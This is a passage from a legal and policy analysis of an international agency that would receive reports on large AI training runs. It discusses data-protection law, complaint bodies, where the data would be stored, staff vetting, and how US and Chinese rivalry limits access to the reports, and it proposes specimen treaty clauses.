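- The country that supplied the information can restrict what the complainant sees, which makes it hard to answer the allegation.
- The Commission usually decides on paper and does not award compensation.
- A complainant cannot appeal. The chamber reopens a case only if somebody discovers a new and important fact.

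These weaknesses might also be a problem under EU law. In *WS v Germany* (2021), a case about a red notice, a German court asked the Court of Justice whether Interpol protected data adequately, but the Court found that question inadmissible. Governments have tolerated Interpol's Commission for four decades, but that does not show that such a body would satisfy *Schrems II*.

The compute agency would have an easier task in one respect. It would hold far fewer names than Interpol, so a small board could examine each case properly. Its treaty could also correct the main faults:

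> A Supervisory Board of seven independent experts shall inspect the Agency's files and decide complaints. It may order the Agency to correct or delete data and to pay compensation. The Agency shall comply within 30 days. No government or Agency official may instruct the Board, or reduce its budget without its consent.

> Anyone, of any nationality, may complain to the Board free of charge. A complainant who disagrees with its decision may take the case to binding arbitration.

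The arbitration clause follows the EPO's model. The Board would need to read every file, even one that a government had classified. If it could not show the complainant a document, it could appoint a security-cleared lawyer to challenge the document on her behalf. China and the United States might accept a few cleared lawyers more readily than full disclosure, but the complainant would be at a disadvantage.

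### Treating the safeguards as sufficient

A provider also needs to know that regulators will accept these safeguards without approving each transfer. The Second Additional Protocol (2022) to the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's cybercrime treaty, contains a useful model. The Protocol lets investigators in one member state directly ask an internet company in another for a subscriber's details, so it covers transfers from private companies to foreign authorities.

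Article 14 of the Protocol sets data-protection rules, including notice of security incidents, remedies, oversight, and limits on use, retention and onward disclosure. Under paragraph 1(d), each state must treat processing under these rules as meeting its own law's requirements for international transfers, and "no further authorisation for transfer shall be required". Two states can also rely on another agreement that already binds them both and protects personal data comprehensively.

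A state may not add further data-protection conditions to a request it dislikes. If the standard rules apply, it can suspend transfers under paragraph 15, but only with substantial evidence that the other state is in systematic or material breach, or is about to commit a material breach. It must normally consult the other state first. This arrangement is much closer to what a reporting system needs than the UN cybercrime convention's general right to refuse.

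The Protocol needs five ratifications to enter into force. Serbia and Japan had ratified it by the end of 2023, and it is unclear whether three more states have done so since. The United States has signed it. China cannot currently join because it is not a party to the Budapest Convention. The EU courts have not ruled on Article 14, so its provision that no further authorisation is necessary has not been tested against the Charter.

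A compute treaty could use similar words:

> Each Party shall treat the safeguards in this Treaty as sufficient under its data-protection law for sending personal data to the Agency. A Party may suspend sending people's names if it has substantial evidence that the Agency has seriously breached these safeguards.

The right to suspend is necessary because *Schrems II* requires European regulators to stop transfers when protection fails in practice. If the right covered only names, the agency would still receive company codes and total operations during a dispute. In China the clause would help only with personal information, since important data would still depend on the standing approval and Chinese legislation.

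### Where to store the reports

Neither the United States nor China has published demands for such an agency, so one can only infer them from their laws and from existing inspection treaties. The United States would almost certainly reject storing the data in mainland China or Hong Kong. China would probably reject storing it on US territory. It would probably also reject using any American cloud company, because a 2018 statute lets US authorities order such a company to hand over data it controls in any country.

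A neutral host such as Austria or Switzerland could satisfy both, if the agency ran its own machines:

> The Agency shall store reports on equipment that it owns and controls, in premises that no government may enter without its consent.

China might still want to keep the site and chip fields at home. The International Atomic Energy Agency's standard safeguards agreement for states without nuclear weapons offers a precedent. It lets a state ask inspectors to examine especially sensitive design information on the state's own premises instead of sending it abroad, as long as the information remains readily available. China could similarly send total operations to Vienna and keep site details in a sealed room in Beijing. But a government that controls the building could find a reason to deny inspectors access, and if the United States demanded a similar room, the agency could never compare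 the two countries' details in one place.

### Staff nationality and clearance

The United States would worry that Chinese staff at the agency might pass reports to the Chinese government, since China's intelligence law requires citizens to support state intelligence work. It would especially object to officials still employed by a Chinese ministry, who would count as covered persons under the Data Security Program. China would have similar fears about American staff and perhaps about citizens of American allies.

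Two rules would help without singling out a country:

> Staff who can read reports shall hold no government post and shall accept no instructions from any government. The Agency shall carry out its own security checks on them.

Governments may not trust the agency to vet its own staff. But if each government vetted its own citizens instead, it could end the career of an official who displeased it. The United States did something like this from 1953 until the 1980s, when it screened Americans for loyalty before they could work for the UN.

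Excluding analysts by nationality would also reduce the number who can examine every part of a training run split among countries. Suppose the agency has twelve analysts: three Americans, three Chinese and six from other countries. If the United States and China each bar the other's citizens from reading their reports, only six analysts can examine all three parts of a run split among Germany, China and the United States. If China also objects to four of these six because they come from American allies, two are left. Software could add up the totals from reports that share a company code without anyone reading them, but people would still have to investigate a match.

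### Access by rival members

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, member states routinely receive one another's declarations so that each can judge the others' compliance. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), by contrast, generally keeps safeguards information from other states and reports its conclusions. Compute reports would have to follow the IAEA's model, because neither the United States nor China would likely let the other read a list of its largest AI projects.

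Denying everyone access to the reports treats members equally, but some governments would want exceptions. The United States might want to share reports with allies but not with countries of concern. EU law would also favour some members, since it would let the agency pass a German owner's name to a country whose adequacy decision covers the receiving authority, but not to China. China could fairly object to both as unequal treatment. The specimen rule on onward sharing allows it with the sender's consent, so groups of allies could also share information that China could not see. A stricter treaty would forbid such sharing even with consent, but that would make the reports less useful to governments that trust one another.

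Secrecy between members also makes it harder to trust the agency's findings. If the agency reported finding no undeclared Chinese training runs, American officials would want to see the evidence, and Chinese officials would want the same for American runs. The Supervisory Board could check how the agency reached its conclusion, but a government that distrusted the agency's staff might distrust the Board too.

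Encryption can limit what any one member can do, but it cannot remove this conflict. Suppose five officials, one American, one Chinese and three from other countries, each hold part of a digital key, and any three together can open a report, so neither rival can open one alone. If two of the other three come from American allies, they and the American can open every Chinese report without China's agreement. China would therefore want a veto, and the United States would want one in return. Each government could then block an inquiry into its own companies. The treaty could confine the vetoes to the site and chip fields and leave company codes and total operations readable without the shared key, so that the agency could at least establish that a divided run had crossed the threshold.
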